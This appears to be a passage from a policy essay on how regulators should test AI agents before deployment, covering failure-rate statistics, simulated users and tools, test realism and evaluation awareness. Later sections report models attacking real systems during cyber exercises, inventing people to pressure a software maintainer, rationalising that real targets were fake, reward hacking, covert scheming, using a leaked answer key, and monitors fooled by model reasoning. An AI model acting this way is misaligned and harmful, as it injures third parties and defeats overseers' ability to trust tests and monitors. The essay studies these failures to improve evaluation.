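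The estimate can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − *γ*, the error for *n* conversations is at most 1/*n* + 2.42√(ln(4/*γ*)/*n*). At 95% confidence, that limit is 16 percentage points for 1,000 conversations. For 200,000 conversations, it is still 1.1 points, or 1,100 per 100,000. The actual error is usually much smaller.

The estimate also depends on how finely the firm sorts its cases. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to conditions that have appeared too few times to support a judgement. It uses data from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. Dividing the data by activity alone gave 14 conditions. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of the movement raised it to 78. The share of use with too little data rose each time.

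With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell in conditions with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found the same percentage in 275 hospital admissions divided by diagnosis, and present this as a sign that the method works in different fields. The match is weak evidence, though, because most diagnoses will have very few admissions when only 275 are spread across many diagnoses. A firm can shrink its blind spot by merging categories, so it should settle on its categories before it sees the results.

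Developers also tend to check the results as they test and stop when the results look good enough. Each check gives them another chance to stop on a lucky result, so an ordinary confidence limit is no longer valid. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) solve this problem for new kinds of failure with a method based on an imaginary gambler.

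In a simple version, the gambler starts with £1 and bets on every session that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. A session without one multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and a session with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the chance were 10%, the bet would be fair (0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1), and the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The developer can therefore check the gambler's total after every session and stop as soon as it reaches £20. If no new kind of failure appears, this takes 32 sessions. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so that a run of early discoveries doesn't ruin the gambler for good.

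Li and colleagues tried this on 5,001 real coding-agent sessions, sorting the failures into 538 kinds. On average, the developer would need 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% per session. That limit is loose because the agents failed in only about 15% of sessions, so the developer could stop testing when two-thirds of the remaining failures were still of kinds it had never seen.

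Checking every session by hand is expensive, so Li and colleagues also tested a version in which a language model grades the sessions and people check a sample. This reduced the number of human checks from 3,045 to 896 but required more sessions, 8,943 in total.

### Rare and severe failures

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all failures as equally serious. If the retailer's agent had a flaw that exposed every customer's account once in 10 million conversations, a representative test of 200,000 conversations would have a 2% chance of including it. At 20 million conversations a year, the agent would expose the accounts twice a year on average. By the rule of three, the retailer would need 30 million test conversations without this failure to rule out a rate that high. OpenAI's replay method has the same weakness.

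The retailer needs far fewer test conversations if it knows which situation is dangerous. Suppose one conversation in a million involves a fraudster with a stolen identity document. The retailer simulates 3,000 of these attempts, and the agent resists them all. Its failure rate in such conversations is then probably below 0.1%, so this fraud should succeed in fewer than one conversation in a billion. Showing that with a representative sample would take 3 billion conversations.

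This saving holds only if the simulated fraudsters are as skilful as the real ones and the figure of one in a million is right. Li and colleagues' version for deliberate oversampling also requires the tester to know how much more common each task is in the test than in deployment. For fraud, that ratio can change within days if criminals discover that the agent is easy to fool.

Angell and colleagues oversample the model's answers instead of its inputs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may grant it the next time. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but rose to only 63.9%, so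 testing a single answer per request would have missed this difference between the two models.

Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model by shifting its internal activity towards harmful answers. They sampled answers from the copy and weighted each one by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy is 5,000 times as likely as the real model to produce a harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 100 of 500 sampled answers were harmful and all had this weight, the estimated failure rate would be (100 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 25,000.

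The estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside assessor would need the developer's cooperation. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. For an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls, the statistical weights could become as extreme as those in the retailer's logged conversations.

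A different problem is that a released model will receive far more requests than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test request is to cause the harmful behaviour, then use the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest in a much larger set of requests.

If the worst request in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing harm and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance, the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will shrink by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst request in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 500, and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

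Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

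That is accurate enough for a warning but too rough for a fixed limit. The forecasts also assume that requests after release come from the same population as those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the populations differ or when attackers adapt to the model.

Testers can also search directly for an input that causes the failure, but failing to find one proves little. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one search-based method often finds no triggering input for the rarest behaviours and so estimates their probability as zero. The retailer's regulator shouldn't accept a zero obtained this way as a failure rate.

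### Why a rule needs two sets of tests

A regulator should require both a representative sample and a set of severe cases, with separate results for each. The firm can use the representative sample to estimate the overall failure rate and how often new situations turn up, but the sample will contain few or no attempts at serious fraud. The severe cases are chosen for the harm a failure would cause, however rarely they occur. They can reveal a dangerous weakness, but the firm can't calculate an overall failure rate from them unless it knows how common they are in deployment.

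Merging the fraud results with the ordinary ones would hide the agent's weakness against fraud. Suppose the retailer adds 3,000 fraud attempts to the 200,000 ordinary conversations, and the agent gives the fraudster an account in five of those attempts. Together with the earlier eight wrongful changes, that makes 13 failures in 203,000 conversations, or 6.4 per 100,000. The combined rate is still under the limit of 10, even though one in 600 skilled fraud attempts succeeds. In the vehicle industry, ISO 34505 already lists frequency and criticality as separate criteria for evaluating test cases, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*.

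The firm can draw the representative sample from its records, but it shouldn't be the only one to choose the severe cases. The regulator could add some from other firms' incidents and keep part of the set secret so that the firm can't train its agent to pass those cases. When the supervised pilot turns up a situation that isn't on the list of conditions, such as a customer whose account a former partner still controls, the firm should add it. If a mistake in that situation could do serious harm, the firm should also add a few hundred versions of it to the severe set before the next release.

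## How real must the tools and users be, and how real can they safely be?

The retailer's tests could cover every important situation and still use a simulated database that never fails and simulated customers who never lose patience. More realistic simulations cost more money, and the most realistic tests expose real people to the agent's mistakes. A regulator therefore has to decide how realistic a test must be to support its result, and which kinds of realism are too dangerous to require.

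### Four ways to supply a tool

When the agent looks up an order or pays a refund during a test, something has to answer it. Testers have four main options:

| Source of the answers | What it reproduces | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers | The real service's data and wording | Requests that nobody recorded, and any change the agent makes |
| A language model | A plausible answer to any request | The service's exact rules, and a reliable memory of earlier changes |
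| A sandboxed copy | The real software, its rules and its stored data | Heavy traffic, outages and other companies' systems |
| Read-only access to the live service | Current data, real delays and real errors | Everything that follows a change |

A simulated tool's realism depends heavily on *stored state*, the data a tool keeps from one call to the next. Suppose the agent refunds £60 and then looks up the order to confirm it. A recording from before the refund still shows the money as owed, so a careful agent might pay again, and the tester would blame the agent for a mistake the recording caused. A language model simulating the tool may keep track of the refund for a few messages and then contradict itself. OpenAI's imitation tools became convincing only with a copy of the code and records of past calls.

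A sandboxed copy is the real software running in isolation. It records the refund and rejects invalid account numbers, but with only one user it is rarely slow or overloaded. Liu and colleagues recommend adding timeouts and partial failures, for example by making the first call fail to see whether the agent recovers. They also suggest adding tools that overlap, have misleading names or charge hidden fees.

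Suppose the retailer's live refund service times out on 1% of calls, and in half of those cases the refund has already gone through. An agent that retries after each timeout will pay twice in 500 of every 100,000 refunds. Testing the agent on a copy that never times out would miss this error. The retailer can measure how often the live service times out and make the copy time out just as often, without sending real money.

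Read-only access provides real delays without having to simulate them, but the test has to stop or switch to simulated responses as soon as the agent tries to change something. It also lets an untested agent read real customers' records. For most of the retailer's tests, a sandboxed copy with deliberate faults is probably the better choice.

### Who plays the customer?

The simplest simulated customer is a script that sends the same messages whatever the agent replies. Scripts are good for exact checks, such as whether the agent refuses a refund of £200.01, but their messages may stop making sense once the agent asks something unexpected.

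Most large tests now use a language model to answer the agent's questions. People paid to play the user add real misunderstandings and impatience, but they have little reason to argue for half an hour about £60 they will never receive.

Two research teams compared simulated customers with paid people on τ-bench, a public test in which an agent serves airline and retail customers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Over 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A firm could therefore raise its score by almost 9 percentage points by changing the simulated customer, without improving its agent.

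They then recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a separate comparison on 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had completed in all five. The agent's simulated success rate across the 18 tasks was 50% by design. Its success rate with American participants was 45.2%, which looks close.

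The gap was much larger at individual levels, averaging 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. These opposite errors largely cancelled out in the total.

The result for the hardest tasks may partly reflect how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five runs in a row, so some tasks at the bottom level were probably easier than they looked. This selection effect can't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because repeating those tasks with simulated customers would, if anything, have moved the rate up towards the overall average of about 68%. But only three tasks were at that level, so the size of the drop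 is uncertain.

The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was wider, at 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulated customers were the poorest guide for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indians. A retailer that relied on them could fail to notice that its service works badly for a particular group of customers.

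Human participants are an imperfect reference too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some participants misunderstood or only partly followed their instructions. Real customers have no such instructions to misunderstand, though they do forget things.

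### Customers who are too easy

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people, 31 simulated customers and all 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It therefore failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the easiest simulator.

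The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They tended to give all their details at once, whereas a person might say only that they needed help with a return. GPT-4o's messages were polite 49.0% of the time and short 1.0% of the time, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. When something went wrong, simulated customers often suggested another approach instead of complaining.

Using a more capable model doesn't reliably fix this. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success rates matched those seen with human users. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour scored lower. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

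The evidence on better instructions is mixed. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite could reduce the mismatch for some groups. Zhou and colleagues wrote more elaborate instructions based on their own findings, and some habits became more human. But on the 50 tasks they tried, the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the success rates moved further from the rates with real people.

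Having the simulated customer grade the agent adds another source of error. In the larger study, GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and willingness to use it again. τ-bench's automatic check of the database also often disagreed with people, who judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check were successful and that 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The retailer would need both customer ratings and database checks, because an impostor who was given access to someone else's account would be very satisfied with the agent.

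Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes that the losses from unrepresentative tasks, simulated users and unreliable grading compound. If these stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the useful signal, multiplying the three leaves 42%. Caban presents this as a conceptual bound, not a theorem. It would be a poor basis for a legal limit, since nobody can yet measure all three losses and errors can cancel out. But it helps explain why perfect agreement between graders can't make up for unrealistic simulated users.

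Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each area and includes easy and hard cases. This seems a reasonable rule for the retailer. With about 160 conversations of each kind, the retailer would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8%. The participants should speak and write as its customers do. A set this small would almost certainly contain no wrongful account changes, so the retailer would have to compare more common errors, such as skipped identity checks.

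### Does more realism change the result?

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that if regulators set a minimum score for how real a test looks, meeting it could be expensive and reveal little.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) describes an experiment with Petri, a program in which one language model invents a situation to test another. Petri normally makes up the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tools and any code, but here the researchers gave it a library of real ones. The model under test had to repair some software without changing the tests that checked it, although one of those tests was impossible to pass. Changing the tests counted as *reward hacking*, or getting a good score without doing the task.

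Another model was given pairs of transcripts, one real and one from a test, and had to pick the real one, as in OpenAI's check of its imitation tools. The *realism win rate* is how often it wrongly picked the test, so a perfect imitation would score about 50%. With the real materials, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

This evidence is preliminary. Each condition had about 50 tests, so if the rates were near 50%, a change of 15 percentage points would usually have gone undetected. The main result was for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. An older model cheated slightly more in the realistic tests, but that difference was also uncertain. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether its surroundings are real, in which case a win rate of 32.8% might still be too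 low to matter.

Even so, the finding is a reason not to set a minimum realism score. A firm could spend months raising its score without making its forecasts any more accurate. A more useful rule would require the firm to run the same test at two levels of realism and report both results. If the retailer's agent skipped identity checks equally often with an invented database and with a sandboxed copy, the regulator would have some reason to accept the cheaper test for that behaviour. If the rates differed, the firm would have to find out why.

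A realism score can also penalise a test for covering an unusual subject. In a more dramatic scenario from Kissane and colleagues, in which a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero despite the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the new version raised it only to 19.3%. Real conversations about harmful subjects also looked less real to the judge than ordinary ones. A firm under pressure to reach a minimum score might therefore drop its fraud tests, the tests the regulator most needs.

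Adding detail can also cause new faults. Real materials made the coding tests look less artificially tidy, but the imitation tools contradicted themselves slightly more often, probably because Petri had more details to keep consistent. In a separate trial of ordinary chats, examples of real users' messages hardly improved the realism of the invented ones. The retailer could probably improve its imitation software more easily than its imitation customers.

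### When a simulated pass fails in a real home

The smart-home experiments by Zhan and colleagues show how a regulator could check simulated passes one at a time. The researchers sent the same commands, with the same timing, to a simulated home and a real one, then judged both by the same criterion. A camera recorded the real lights, but its evidence counted only if a check that day had first confirmed that it could distinguish on from off. In some sessions, it failed this check because of sunlight or dusk.

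How many of the simulator's 240 passes failed in the real home depended on what the researchers checked and when:

| Check in the real home | Simulated passes that failed |
|---|---|
| Completion, as soon as the command returned | 240 of 240 |
| The state reported by the software after a set delay | 20 of 240 |
| The light seen by the camera after a set delay | 42 of 240 |
| The light after everything had settled | 0 of 240 |

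All four results come from the same 240 trials, so "the simulator is 82.5% accurate" would be a misleading summary. The retailer's refund tool has a similar problem if it returns "accepted" hours before the bank pays. An agent that tells a customer at noon that the money has arrived would be wrong, although the same statement would be true by evening. The record of a pass should therefore include what the tester checked and when.

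Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict failures on a route they had left out of their measurements, in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. The passes on this route came from an intermediate stage, in which the home's real control software ran virtual devices. When they replaced the virtual devices with physical ones, the camera recorded failures in 7 of the 36 cases that had passed in the first round and 31 of the 96 in the second. Software that had passed with virtual devices therefore still needed a test with physical ones.

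Their prediction method used the type of check, the direction of the switch and the route. In all 11 sessions, it beat a simpler method that ignored the type of check. But in the second round, under controlled lighting, a table of past delays for each device beat it in seven of the eight sessions. A firm whose service rarely changes may need only careful local measurements, not an elaborate model of its simulator's faults.

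A second simulator didn't help. It agreed with the first on every case both could judge, yet the camera showed that 21 of the second simulator's 120 passes were actually failures. A regulator shouldn't accept agreement between two simulators as independent confirmation, since both may leave out the same thing.

The retailer's regulator could use Zhan and colleagues' three verdicts, *clear*, *escalate* and *abstain*. An assessor could compare 500 refunds in the sandboxed copy with matching ones in the supervised pilot. The verdict would be *clear* if the bank's records confirmed the live payments, *escalate* if some had gone to the wrong account, and *abstain* if the records were missing. After an *abstain* verdict, the regulator should withhold permission for the next stage, because otherwise a firm could benefit from not collecting the records.

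The results come mainly from lights in one home. At two other sites, the devices reported a change only after it had happened, and the researchers found no false passes on the checks they could make. The cameras there were too slow to judge changes of less than a second, so the method gave no verdict on those. A simulator's record in one home, or at one retailer, may not hold at another with different equipment.

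### Tests that reached real systems

Cybersecurity tests show why a regulator can't simply ask for as much realism as possible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to find text hidden on an imitation company's computers. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed.

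In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had entered real organisations' systems. In the incident with the most serious impact, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. In September, after a wider search, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January.

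In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

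False instructions made the tests both dangerous and hard to interpret. A model that attacks a real company after being told by its testers that nothing is real may be reckless, misinformed or both. Anthropic needed many more experiments to separate these explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5 usually continued despite clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A secure barrier would have prevented all of the harm, and accurate instructions would probably have prevented some of it.

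Anthropic later rebuilt the situation as a safe simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But in every harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. The program running the simulation was also set up to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these rates imply for real use. The original incidents were informative because the targets were real, and making the simulation safe meant removing those real targets.

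### Checking the boundary and the briefing

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with weaker safeguards against hacking. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Before the main test, they should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment's isolation, under close supervision, and check that each task is possible, because an agent that can't finish a task may look for a solution elsewhere.

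Anthropic also recommends that the briefing state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the block on internet access fails, whereas the description becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as imaginary.

A regulator could turn these practices into two requirements. Before each test, someone who didn't build the environment would have to check what the agent can reach and record the result. And everything the agent is told about its access and permissions would have to be true. Neither requirement would rule out simulated customers or oblige the retailer to tell the agent that a conversation is a test. For example, the retailer could tell its agent to refund no more than £200 and to contact nobody except the customer, and both instructions would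 apply equally in the test and in deployment.

These checks would not be enough when testers connect a model to the internet on purpose, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its July test. Someone then has to watch the run and be able to stop it. Anthropic recommends automatic monitoring that can end a run, but one of its existing monitors, which reviewed transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident. The monitor had treated everything as simulated because of the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A regulator should therefore require at least one monitor that judges only the agent's actions and does not see its reasoning.

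### Testing on real customers

The retailer can get closer to deployment in three ways, each with a different risk to customers.

In *shadow running*, the agent receives copies of real messages while a clerk serves the customer. The retailer records what the agent would have done, but none of it takes effect. The test therefore uses real requests, including rare ones that nobody thought to simulate. But the customer answers the clerk, so the comparison is reliable only until the agent's replies diverge from the clerk's. Customers' messages also go to a system they may not know about. And if someone mistakenly gives the shadow agent permission to pay refunds, a customer could be refunded twice, so the boundary needs the same check as in a sealed test.

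In a supervised pilot, the agent talks to customers but a clerk approves its actions. Suppose it proposes wrongful account changes at the reweighted rate of 8.1 per 100,000. Over 30,000 conversations, the retailer would expect two or three. If clerks catch 95% of them, the chance that any customer is harmed is about one in nine. But a clerk who has approved thousands of correct changes may stop reading them carefully. The retailer could measure this by occasionally inserting wrong proposals that the system would never carry out, and counting how many the clerks reject.

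In a *staged release*, the agent works without approval but serves only a small share of customers at first. At 20 million conversations a year, 1% is about 550 a day, so reaching 30,000 would take nearly two months. Suppose the agent is far worse than expected, making one wrongful change in every 1,000 conversations, and nobody notices for 30 days. About 16 people would be harmed if it served 1% of customers, compared with about 1,600 in a full release.

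A staged release is the most faithful of the three because the agent's actions have their full consequences, which also means that its failures do the most harm. A regulator should normally ask for shadow running and a supervised pilot first. It could then require the retailer to reverse each wrongful change made during the release, compensate the customer, and stop the release if such changes exceed a set number. The release could start with low-value refunds and add account changes later, because mistaken refunds are easier to correct.

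Consent is harder to arrange. The participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study agreed to take part and could leave at any time. The retailer could tell its customers about the trial and let them choose a clerk instead, although those who accept may be more patient than those who refuse. But if the agent confuses two relatives at the same address, the person who loses access to an account may never have contacted the retailer. The organisations in Anthropic's incidents had not consented either.

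For some behaviour, no live trial is acceptable. A regulator can't give an agent access to strangers' computers to find out whether it will attack them. The regulator would have to rely on a sealed test, accept weaker evidence, and allow a smaller next stage, such as one where the agent can reach only a short list of approved systems.

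## What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

A sealed test is the only safe way to find out whether an agent would attack strangers' computers, but its results are good evidence only if the agent behaves in the test as it would outside. The same condition applies to tests for milder failures. Suppose the retailer's agent notices that every simulated customer writes in complete sentences and concludes that none of them are real. It might then check identities more carefully than usual because it expects to be graded, or less carefully because no real account is at risk.

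### Four meanings of test awareness

*Test awareness*, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness, is a model's recognition that it is in a test. People use the term for four different things:

- *Telling when asked.* Someone shows the agent a conversation and asks whether it came from a test, and the agent answers correctly.
- *Saying so unprompted.* While working, the agent writes that a customer looks simulated.
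- *Representing it internally.* The agent's internal activity differs between tests and real use, whether or not it writes anything about the difference.
- *Acting on it.* The agent treats a simulated customer differently from a real one.

An agent could do the first three and still treat everyone alike. Its test results would then be as accurate as ever, because only a change in behaviour biases them.

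*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring that change as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in deployment-like conditions, on the same tasks. If the retailer's agent skips the identity check in 2% of test conversations and 6% of real ones, the difference is −4 percentage points. An average over both settings hides this difference. With equal numbers of test and real conversations, the average is 4%, the same as for an agent that skips the check 4% of the time in both settings.

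A model's awareness that it is being tested can make its conduct look better or worse than it is, and can also inflate its scores on tests of ability. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and had then found and used the answer key.

### Can models recognise a test when asked?

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored nine then-leading models by *AUROC*, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks.

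In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors. Those developers have since released stronger models, so the best score today is probably higher.

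The measurement has its own biases. In a side experiment, six models judged their own and each other's real-use transcripts. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most realistic. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in the scores, although it should have explained none. The effect remained even when another model rewrote as many as nine of the last messages. A set of questions that suited one model could also lower another's score by up to 0.08.

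So if the retailer compared a new agent's test conversations with an old agent's real ones, it would partly be measuring the difference between the two agents' writing styles. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same family of models where possible.

An overall score also doesn't show which clues exposed the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, from April 2026, separates clues in the task from clues in the setting. AISI summarised tasks from records of its own staff working with a coding agent, then reran them with a language model imitating the users and tools, so the tasks were ordinary and only the setting was artificial. Three Claude models saw a real and an imitation transcript side by side and had to pick the imitation. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

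AISI also put the models in an invented situation where they could sabotage AI safety research. The simulated users and tools were of the same quality, but the models identified the tests much more reliably, often because the situation was so sensitive. Better simulation can therefore hide that a setting is artificial, but not that a task is unusual. The retailer could probably make a routine refund test hard to recognise, but a test in which the agent happens to find the password to every customer's account would be suspicious however realistic the customers were.

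### What models say and what they represent

In AISI's invented research scenarios, with written reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Many of these were passing remarks, after which the model continued as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI couldn't read its reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't suspect one.

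These rates also depend on which attempts testers count. AISI's test program could go back and try another approach when a model became suspicious, so the final attempt usually contained fewer signs of awareness than the earlier ones. AISI reported final and earlier attempts separately. A firm that reported only the final attempts would make its test look more convincing than it was.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared six open models' written answers with their internal activity. In every model, a simple measure of that activity at the model's best layer distinguished benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. But when each model answered 1,000 benchmark questions three times, at least 93.9% of its answers contained no sign that it was aware of being tested. The internal measure also hardly predicted which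 answers would contain such a sign. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and a random measure did better for four of the six models.

The evidence from the models' internal activity isn't conclusive, because benchmark questions also differ from users' messages in topic, style and length. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activity of some models towards the "test" side, those models mentioned tests more often, so the link between the activity and the words was at least partly causal. The study didn't examine whether the models also behaved differently.

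Anthropic has found a similar gap between what its own models say and internal signs that they recognize a test. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found these signs in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in 16% of a test for destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. In one of Anthropic's alignment tests, a Claude model mentioned the test in only about 9% of transcripts. A regulator therefore can't treat a model's silence as evidence that it hasn't noticed the test.

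### Does awareness change behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research. They trained models not to *scheme*, or secretly pursue aims that their developers or users wouldn't approve of. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also reasoned more often about whether they were in a test, so part of what they learned might have been to recognise tests and behave well in them.

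The researchers checked this by altering the models' reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being tested and less common when they introduced such thoughts. Awareness therefore caused some of the good behaviour. We still don't know how much of the improvement would persist in real use, because the models were in a test environment even when those thoughts were suppressed.

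Later studies disagree about how large such effects are. Among those that Heidari and colleagues cite, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) conclude that awareness of being tested has a limited effect on behaviour, while Aranguri and Bloom (2026) conclude that stated awareness inflates measured safety. Both could be right, because the effect may be large for covert actions and negligible for tasks such as arithmetic. The retailer would therefore have to measure it for identity checks and wrongful refunds.

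### Telling a model that its target is real

If a model behaves differently because it thinks its test environment isn't real, the simplest remedy would be to tell it that the environment is real. AISI's July 2026 incident was an unplanned opportunity to test this.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' hacking filters. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. A mistake in the instructions had led some agents to believe the exercise had no permitted solution, but Mythos 5 also broke the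 rules in runs where it had what it needed to solve it properly.

When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack with imitation tools, Mythos 5 kept attacking no matter how much evidence they added that the maintainer was real. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of evidence, so even at the highest level the true attack rate is very unlikely to be below 89%. When asked separately, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, after about four pieces of evidence, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task.

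The information therefore changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor arguments that the person was simulated. It cited the fact that the dates were in 2026, although that was the correct year. It also argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated and none that the maintainer was real. They suspect that training had rewarded reasoning that lets the model finish its task.

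The explicit order not to attack worked much better, but 3 failures in 25 runs are consistent with a true failure rate from about 3% to 31%. And a test that includes an order shows only how the model behaves under that order. If the retailer tests its agent with the instruction "never change an account without checking identity", the result applies to deployment only if the deployed agent gets the same instruction.

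A regulator therefore shouldn't let a firm tell the model "these customers are real" in place of running a realistic test. In a simulation the sentence would be false, the model might not believe it, and even a model that believed it might not act on it. The evidence comes from a single situation and the replay was also a simulation, so it doesn't show what Mythos 5 would do if fully convinced. But it is enough to put the burden of proof on a firm that wants to rely on such a sentence.

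### Are newer models safer or more suspicious?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 similar simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

That looks like rapid progress at Anthropic, but its newer models also suspected a test of their conduct much more often, although Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility in only 2% of runs. Because of this greater suspicion, Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall is due to better behaviour and how much to better recognition of tests. Anthropic found that biased reasoning of this kind had declined across its models. It believes that changes in training are responsible and offers some evidence, but better recognition could also have contributed.

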